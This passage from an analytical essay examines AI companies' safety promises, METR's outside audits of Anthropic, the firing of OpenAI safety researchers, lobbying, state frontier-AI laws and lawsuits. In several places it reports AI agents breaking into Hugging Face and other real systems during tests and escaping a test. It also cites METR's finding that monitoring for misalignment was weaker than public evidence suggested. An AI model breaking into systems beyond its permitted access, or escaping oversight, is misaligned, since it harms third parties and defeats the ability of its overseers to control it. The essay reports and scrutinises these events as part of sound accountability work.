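The accord resembles ethics washing as Wagner described it. Zuckerberg said the leaders had drafted the principles, so the people affected by their products had no part in writing them. Huang called the technology "so consequential to humanity" and promised to advance it responsibly, but gave no one a way to enforce that promise.

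It is less clear that the accord displaced a law. Trump already opposed federal legislation, and Congress was deadlocked. The signers also wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", and companies determined to avoid regulation would have had little reason to say so. Within about three months of securing voluntary commitments from companies, Biden issued an executive order that required some developers to report their safety tests. The accord did not give the companies immunity either, since California sued OpenAI less than ten weeks later.

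### Frameworks kept, loosened and broken

Companies have sometimes kept safety promises that cost them money. Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October 2026 after Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, published a list of its failings. Amodei said the company had delayed its Mythos model, put strict biological safeguards on its products and supported California's law on frontier AI when regulation was unpopular. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk and often criticises Anthropic, covers the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) and agrees that these decisions were expensive.

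In its August 2026 risk report, however, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its biological safeguards that it had failed to notice for eleven months. The gap was in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic raised its estimate of the earlier risk as a result, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had failed to keep a promise, and the public knows this because it disclosed the failure.

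Other promises became weaker. In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic said it would have to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to keep them safe. Calvin says the policy's third version drops the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

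The argument for such exceptions is that if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the public may be no safer. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows the others that they can build AI responsibly, and he thinks this works far better from the front. But the company itself decides when an exception applies, and the exceptions make its promises weakest when competition is most intense, which is when outsiders most need them.

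Some companies simply missed what they had promised:

- In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team that May.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international pledge, which Google denied.
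- xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, said it would revise it within three months, and took about six.

The main consequence in each case was bad publicity. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a framework, so a similar lapse there could now break the law.

OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and moved its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This could bring safety work closer to the people who build the models, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to identify who is responsible. The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that staff had raised security concerns months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that these concerns went unheeded. Duball summarises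 emails seen by the newspaper, in which executives pushed for faster testing. The debate mostly lacks this kind of evidence about motive. The emails suggest that executives were in a hurry, but they don't show why the company talks about safety in public.

Several of the broken promises concerned the catastrophic risks that companies talk about most, which is evidence against the idea that companies neglect only present harms.

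### What system cards report about bias

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what they found. The format descends from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues wrote while at Google. They wanted developers to state what a model was for and to report its performance separately for different groups, such as darker-skinned women. Today's cards are much longer but often omit this breakdown by group.

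The companies' disclosures usually contain only a few standard tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported results on BBQ, which asks questions that invite a stereotyped answer. By 2025 they were publishing scores for its ambiguous version as well as the easier one, and their best models answered nearly all the ambiguous questions correctly. That is real progress, but a model can avoid stereotypes on a multiple-choice test and still score CVs unfairly, and the dialect experiments found prejudice that direct questions missed.

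In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 post-release evaluations, and interviewed developers. The companies' reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental effects had declined over time. Academics and nonprofits covered bias more thoroughly, but outsiders can't find out where the training data came from, who moderated it or what resources the computers used. Developers said in the interviews that they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

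The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose. In the first edition in 2023, ten companies earned an average of 17% of the available points for information about data workers and 11% for information about their models' effects on users and society. The average total score rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in December 2025. New questions and newly added companies explain part of the fall, but Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35.

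IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and xAI 14. The five signers of the White House accord that the index covered averaged about 33. IBM has a commercial reason to be open because it mostly sells smaller models to businesses that want to know what they are buying. The leading developers fear copyright lawsuits and competitors. Those are understandable reasons for secrecy, but they are unrelated to protecting humanity, and IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than they do and stay in business.

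### The developers' own work on present harms

Companies can fairly say that critics overlook some of their research. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Alex Tamkin, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's Claude 2 model on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan or a visa, varying the person's age, sex and race. Without correction, the model favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured people over 60. Telling it that discrimination was illegal greatly reduced the differences. Anthropic published the test so others could use it, and said it did not endorse using models to make such decisions.

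In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI researchers tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently based on their names. They took real requests and changed only the user's name. Asked for simple "ECE" projects, an older model gave a user called Jessica ideas for early childhood education and a user called William ideas for electrical and computer engineering. Overall, the names made no difference to the quality of the answers, and about one answer in a thousand reflected a harmful stereotype, though the rate reached one in a hundred for some tasks with the oldest model. OpenAI used another of its models to judge the answers, and that model agreed with human raters much more often about gender than about race. The study was also limited to English.

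A year later OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users a week, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI published the estimate two months after the Raines sued over their son's death, and also announced changes that it said made the model respond better. The estimate was very unflattering to the company, and outsiders could not have calculated it.

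These studies refute the claim that developers ignore present harms. They are weaker evidence of accountability, because the companies chose the questions, owned the data and could have withheld the results. The studies also concern people who use the products or are described in their answers, while the companies have published nothing nearly as detailed on the pay and health of the workers who label their data.

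### Who can audit, and who can publish

Outside audits are supposed to solve this problem, but whether they do depends largely on their terms. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired an auditor and announced in January 2021 that an independent audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and found that it covered only one narrow use of the software, and that HireVue made readers accept restrictions before they could download it. The auditor may have done honest work, but HireVue controlled what the public heard about it.

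Researchers who study bias have usually had worse access to AI models than people who evaluate catastrophic risks. They often have no agreement with the company and use ordinary accounts, which the company can suspend if the tests break its terms of service. In March 2024, hundreds of researchers asked AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish people for testing models in good faith.

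The best-known outside reviewers work at METR, a nonprofit that has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe caused by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, though not negligible, but called several of the supporting claims weak. Its reviewers admitted that they would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) more harshly criticized another report, on the danger of AI automating research: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

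Three more publications that autumn show how much the terms of access can vary:

| Date in 2026 | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Test scores, answers to questions, an interview, ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| 20 October | Risk from misaligned models | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact it, but removed nothing |
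| 5 November | AI speeding up Anthropic's own research | Extensive private data | Could redact private information, and removed most of the best evidence |

The October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was the most damaging. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

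Anthropic could have blocked this review and didn't, which counts against the claim that it uses outside evaluators only for appearances. No reader of the public report could have discovered the last finding. The reviewers were able to disclose that the examples they had to withhold made Anthropic look worse.

春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that from 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and kept no veto over their published analysis. The greater access came with more secrecy, as Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI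 developers".

This reason is both a safety argument and a commercial one. Anthropic believes that faster AI development is dangerous, so keeping its methods from rivals may make the world safer. It also protects Anthropic's lead. An outsider can't tell which motive was behind a particular deletion, and the public loses the same information either way. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, which at least lets readers know how much they are taking on trust.

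In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the report, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The review is a good example of what an auditor adds to a company's judgement of its own models.

The prospect of an audit can help even before the auditor starts work. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases of its models breaking into real systems. While gathering material for METR, the company came across transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth case in them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

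### METR's independence

Gebru doubts that METR is independent enough to check Anthropic. In an interview published by Sina, she says effective altruists fund METR and names Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who led Anthropic's first large investment round. She adds that evaluators and company staff live together, share a social circle and marry one another. She does not consider METR's work on runaway models a real audit, and wants experienced cybersecurity specialists to examine the companies' security instead.

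METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that it understates the problem, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw.

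METR's account of its funding differs from what Gebru's description suggests. METR has said that it relies on donations and doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. In 2024 it announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists brought together by the conference organiser TED. METR (2026) noted that the September evaluation of Mythos 5.1 was also unpaid. Refusing fees removes one conflict of interest that ordinary auditors have. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, approved Enron's misleading accounts and earned $52 million from Enron in the year before the company collapsed.

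METR depends on AI companies for access. An evaluator who offends a company may not be invited back, and Gyges points out that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, and they can order it to change its behaviour.

METR's reviews are the best evidence about its independence. Its evaluators wrote that Anthropic's report failed to support its conclusion and that the company's monitoring was worse than it looked, so friendship evidently didn't stop them from criticising Anthropic. Shared assumptions are harder to detect. METR and Anthropic agree about which dangers are worth measuring, whereas a reviewer from a civil rights group might have begun by asking why a 186-page report on risk had so little to do with discrimination. Gebru's specialists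 would bring a different skill but wouldn't fill that gap, because they too would be looking at security.

In Bovens's terms, METR is a forum that can question and judge, but its only sanction is publicity. The accord could strengthen this arrangement by making external audits routine, or weaken it if companies choose their auditors freely. Accounting firms are already interested. Megan Duggan, a partner at Ernst & Young, advises directors on overseeing AI in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026). After Enron, Congress created a public body to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, but no comparable body exists for AI auditors.

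### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Two days after Brockman signed the accord, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

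The researchers give a different account. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

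The fired OpenAI safety researchers addressed their open letter to several of the company's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes them as writing that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal a week earlier.

OpenAI gave no details of what the three had shared, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. The company may have had an ordinary reason to act, since inviting an auditor doesn't entitle every employee to share whatever they like. It had made a similar accusation in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that his supposed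 leak was a safety planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comment after removing the sensitive parts.

The dispute resembles the one at Google in 2021, when the company dismissed Margaret Mitchell for breaking its security rules. Mitchell studied present harms, while the OpenAI researchers studied the control of advanced AI. Companies talk most about the latter kind of safety, but a commitment to it did not protect the researchers. OpenAI could dismiss them under its rules on confidential information without appealing to safety.

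Whatever OpenAI intended, the dismissals could make outside audits less effective. An evaluator working inside the company can read its documents, but often needs employees to explain them and point out what is missing. Employees who think they might be fired for a candid answer will probably say less, so the evaluator may never know what to ask.

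## Lobbying, liability and lawsuits based on safety claims

Courts and regulators can compel a company's employees to answer questions, while outside evaluators can only ask. AI companies therefore care a great deal about the laws that determine when they must answer and what they must pay. They have used claims about safety to argue for weaker laws, and their opponents have begun to use the same claims against them.

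### How companies influence AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as regulatory capture only if industry influenced it and it goes against the public interest. Under this definition, a company hasn't captured legislators if it persuades them to pass a good law, or if it lobbies for a bad law and fails.

In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. These were the channels of influence that the experts named most often:

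| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that rules would lose an arms race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that depend on industry's computers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing outside experts as out of date |
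| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Agenda-setting comes closest to what Gebru and Torres describe, because it affects which problems lawmakers try to solve. Some experts worried that voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's safety framework, set the agenda for later regulation. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, which they know far more about than the government.

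Most of the experts feared that industry capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured American policy. The group was small, and its members gave their opinions before any American state had passed a law on frontier models.

Lobbying has grown quickly since then. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying that year and $1.76 million in 2024. The biggest spender, Meta, was not known for apocalyptic warnings. It spent more than $24 million on lobbying in 2024, on AI and other issues, while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was dismissing fears of extinction.

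Companies also fund opposite sides in elections. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund called Leading the Future. Its first target, in November 2025, was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on catastrophic AI risk. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation.

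In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) labelled 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found attempts to justify regulatory capture in 49. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. None of the 11 recurring arguments was about safety or extinction.

The counts are rough. Before discussing their labels, the two readers of each article agreed completely on 21 articles and not at all on 35. News reports also miss what companies say in private. Still, if safety were the industry's main argument against regulation, it should have appeared on the list.

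### Claims that safety science is too young for binding rules

A company can use a safety measure to keep regulation away even if the measure works. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how this can happen with safety tests:

1. Companies promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has become dangerous. They present the tests as rigorous enough to rely on.

2. When lawmakers propose binding rules, companies reply that the science of testing is too young.

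3. Companies and governments pay for research to improve the tests.

4. The research makes the tests more credible, which strengthens the case for leaving the voluntary promises in place.

Critics quote Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's comment on SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". He had a point, since several safety tests turned out to measure something other than what they were meant to. But a test too unreliable to write into law is also weak evidence that a model is safe to sell. Anthropic did tell California's governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

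Google made a similar argument about privacy, telling the European Union that technologies that protect personal data would make it difficult to give officials the direct access to datasets that a draft of the AI Act required. Limiting this access affects the information step of accountability, although the technologies may indeed protect privacy. Yew and Judge don't argue that they fail to do so, so their criticism is more about effect than intent.

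Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the AI Act while Sam Altman was publicly calling for global regulation. The company had argued in a paper for European officials, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a similar reversal in California, where much of the industry fought SB 1047 after governments had accepted the industry's advice on voluntary testing. These episodes are better evidence of intent than a safety slogan because they show companies asking for rules in general and resisting particular ones. However, a company can sincerely want regulation and still dislike a particular bill.

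### The Illinois bill to limit liability

In February 2026 the Illinois senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would have protected AI developers from some lawsuits if they published safety plans. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, calls it "an initiative of OpenAI". The text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, set these conditions:

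1. The harm had to be "critical", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to contribute through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

2. The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

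3. The developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. It could redact trade secrets from both documents.

4. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify instead by accepting the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency test its models. The model didn't have to pass the agency's tests.

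SB 3444 would have protected AI developers from negligence claims only when the harm was catastrophic. If a model helped somebody make a biological weapon that killed 150 people, their families could normally sue the developer for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Under the bill, they would have had to prove that the developer acted intentionally or recklessly. If the weapon had killed 50 people and injured nobody else, proving negligence would have been enough.

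The bill also treated a model's autonomy as a reason to protect its developer, whereas a California law bars developers from blaming an autonomous AI.

In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while getting the technology "into the hands of the people and businesses". Anat Lior, who studies AI liability, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, so the bill set the bar very low. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Wired, in a report reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), noted that OpenAI had previously opposed bills that might make it liable but had not sought this much protection.

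OpenAI withdrew its support for Illinois bill SB3444 on 12 May and backed mandatory outside audits instead, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). Ten days later, after missing its deadline, the bill went back to the committee that assigns bills, as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records.

SB 3444 is the clearest case of a company offering safety documents in exchange for less accountability. The bill's text explicitly limits liability, so critics don't have to infer that purpose from the company's tone. But the bill would not have changed liability for most present harms. A job applicant rejected by a biased model, or a Southaven resident breathing turbine exhaust, could still have sued. The bill also failed, partly because another company that talks constantly about safety opposed it.

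### Laws on catastrophe and laws on discrimination

Three states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Colorado passed an earlier law on algorithmic discrimination, in which software disadvantages people because of their race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic.

| | Main harm | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
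| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Catastrophe | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Enacted in 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters | Take reasonable care; assess systems; tell people about adverse decisions and allow appeals | Passed in 2024; start postponed to June 2026 |

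California weakened SB 53 before passing it. A California State Assembly analysis records that legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest rules. The newsletter *The Safe Harbor Trap* puts the new threshold at $500 million a year, up from $100 million. It also criticises OpenAI's request for a "safe harbor", which would have let agreements with the federal government replace California's enforceable rules. Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped.

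Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a safe harbor in all three state laws that lets a developer comply by meeting a designated equivalent standard. Illinois and California also limit what local governments can do. California's limit covers only rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a city there can still regulate biased hiring software.

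OpenAI now supports these state AI safety laws. It endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The company uses the term "reverse federalism" for matching state laws becoming a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In August 2026, a month after its own agents had broken out of a test, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing (Goryachev 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). OpenAI gains from having one set of rules, but this extension would bring more of its own conduct under the law.

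A watchdog has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI disputes the claim (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026).

Colorado legislators failed to agree on amendments to the state's AI law in August 2025 and postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, so it had not taken effect two years after it passed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. His order cited Colorado's as an example of what was wrong with them, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

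This contrast seems to support the distraction claim, but the laws differ in other ways. The three catastrophe laws mainly require paperwork from a few very large developers. Colorado's law also covered employers, banks, landlords and insurers that use AI, which gave it many more opponents. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, so attention to catastrophe did not stop the state from acting on discrimination.

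Colorado's law also offered companies some legal protection. If they followed its procedures, a court would presume that they had taken reasonable care. The state's attorney general could rebut that presumption with evidence of carelessness, whereas carelessness alone would not have been enough to overcome the protection in SB 3444.

### Two uses of the capture charge

In October 2025, two weeks after California enacted SB 53, David Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt start-ups. The administration that Sacks advised wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

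His argument relies on the oldest theory of regulatory capture, in which established companies support expensive rules to keep out competitors. SB 53 is a poor example, as Amodei pointed out, because its main duties don't apply to companies with revenue below $500 million. One economist Wei and colleagues interviewed said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Anthropic may still benefit from a law that requires roughly what it already does, since competitors must then pay for the same work.

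Gebru uses the same term to argue for the opposite policy. On Democracy Now! in October 2026 she called fears of extinction overblown and said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". She thinks companies want to police themselves, and she wants governments to enforce existing laws, such as those on discrimination, labour and consumer protection.

SB 53 fits neither account well. Anthropic supported a law that lets a state attorney general seek penalties, so it was asking for more than self-regulation. But the law barely addresses the harms Gebru studies. Both critics would need to show that industry influence made the law worse for the public. The removal of the bill's audit requirement is better evidence of that than Anthropic's warnings.

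### Regulators' inquiries into AI safety

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives customers if it makes a misleading claim that is likely to affect their decisions, so a promise of safety can become evidence against it.

The agency has already used this power on a claim about fairness. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. The agency did not have to prove that the software had caused a wrongful arrest. The company settled and agreed not to misrepresent how well its software works for different groups.

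In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy, and Axios later reported that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

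On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, over their agents' break-ins during tests. The legal basis is the AI Act, which since August 2026 has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

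The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts some research. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers tests of unreleased models. If the lawyers are right, a company could let an agent damage somebody else's servers during a test and face less scrutiny than if a customer had been using the agent.

European law treats catastrophe differently from discrimination, just as American law does. Birhane and colleagues say that successive drafts of the code of practice for general-purpose models weakened its human rights protections until they became optional. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring.

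### Lawsuits over warnings and talk of a slowdown

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. Their evidence includes cyberattacks involving AI and the companies' admissions that AI could one day wipe people out. They argue that companies in any other business would not get away with calling dangerous products inevitable.

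The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including developing AGI and letting AI systems improve themselves. The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

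The nonprofits must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, a requirement California voters imposed in 2004 on private plaintiffs using this law. The state's supreme court has since allowed organisations to count what they spend responding to the practice as a loss. The nonprofits must also persuade a judge to halt much of an industry when no statute bans AGI. California's attorney general has made a more manageable request in his own suit, asking for changes to how OpenAI operates after a particular break-in.

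Whatever its outcome, the suit shows why talk of extinction is a risky way to avoid accountability. An executive who has warned that a product might kill everyone will struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the danger. But a victory would do little directly for people already being harmed, because Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) concentrates on bioweapons and cyberattacks, and the Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide damages for injuries.

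Two months earlier, chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for the opposite reason. They claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in September. Antitrust law forbids such agreements because they can leave customers with worse products or higher prices. The court has not decided whether the companies made such an agreement, and similar public statements don't prove that they did, since companies can reach the same view separately.

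Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption justified by safety would reduce legal accountability, because it would allow conduct that the law otherwise prohibits. With guidance, regulators could explain which conversations are already legal without protecting companies that fix prices.

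Four companies are defendants in two lawsuits, one over their continued development of AI and the other over their leaders' talk of slowing down. Their lawyers may conclude that executives should say less about danger. Saying less would please critics who consider the warnings marketing, but it would also deprive regulators and courts of useful evidence.

### Making companies prove that products are safe

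Gebru wants companies to show that their products are harmless before they sell them. In *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, a Communications of the ACM interview from before the AI Act passed, she asks why technology should be exempt from rules that apply to food, toys, cars and medicine. Under the present system, she says, everyone else is "too bogged down trying to show the harm". The patients whom the American hospital software passed over, for example, had no way of knowing that it had failed them.

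Her four examples have different safety rules. An American drug company must convince a regulator that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Toy makers need tests from an independent laboratory. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the government checks afterwards. The drug model is the strictest, and Birhane and colleagues use thalidomide to explain why. Thalidomide caused birth defects and deaths in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, where a regulator had refused to approve it.

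AI Now Institute's *A roadmap for action* proposes a "zero-trust" agenda, which assumes that companies' assurances are not enough. Tech Policy Press' *The storm clouds looming past the state moratorium* recommends testing before release and throughout a system's life, bans on the worst uses, limits on data collection, and stronger antitrust enforcement.

One objection is that nobody can prove a general model harmless. If a model has a chance *p* of failing seriously on each independent test, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs that probability to be 5% or less, which requires about 3/*p* tests without a failure. For a rate of one in 10,000, that is about 30,000 tests, and repeating them for 100,000 combinations of jobs, languages and groups of people would take about 3 billion.

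A regulator could make approval manageable by considering one use at a time, as drug regulators do. It would also have to decide how much harm is acceptable, just as drug regulators accept some risk from every medicine. But companies update models often, and each update might require new tests. Companies might also test only in the most profitable languages, leaving Tigrinya speakers, for example, without an approved medical chatbot.

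Such regulation could also invite regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers in a hurry may expose the public to this risk, especially in industries that change quickly and where a few companies are very rich and companies know more than their regulators. An approval system would cost a start-up a far larger share of its revenue than a transparency law that exempts it. Sacks's objection to SB 53 would therefore apply more strongly to Gebru's proposal. She could reply that a weak law also benefits large companies by letting them sell harmful products.

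Regulators must also decide which companies safety rules should cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which one company builds a general AI system and another adapts it for a particular purpose. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the second company can make the final product less safe than having no rules. Suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance. Real companies may not behave like those in the model, but the result is a reason not to regulate hospitals and employers that use AI while leaving its developers unregulated.

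Illinois legislators have instead considered making developers pay for harm after it occurs. Senator Rachel Ventura's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, would let people sue over defective design or inadequate warnings, as they can with other products. Ventura told the April hearing that companies were testing powerful systems on the entire public, and mentioned bias in hiring, housing and lending. Cutinello reports that Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association called product rules unsuitable for a technology that keeps changing and responds to users' prompts. Abbate also argued that liability for the ideas AI produces would violate the constitutional right to receive information.

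Product liability doesn't require an agency to approve products, and it would give families like the Raines a clearer claim. It works less well when people don't know that software has harmed them, or when a catastrophe causes more damage than the company could pay for. Testing before release is more useful in those cases because it doesn't depend on a victim coming forward.
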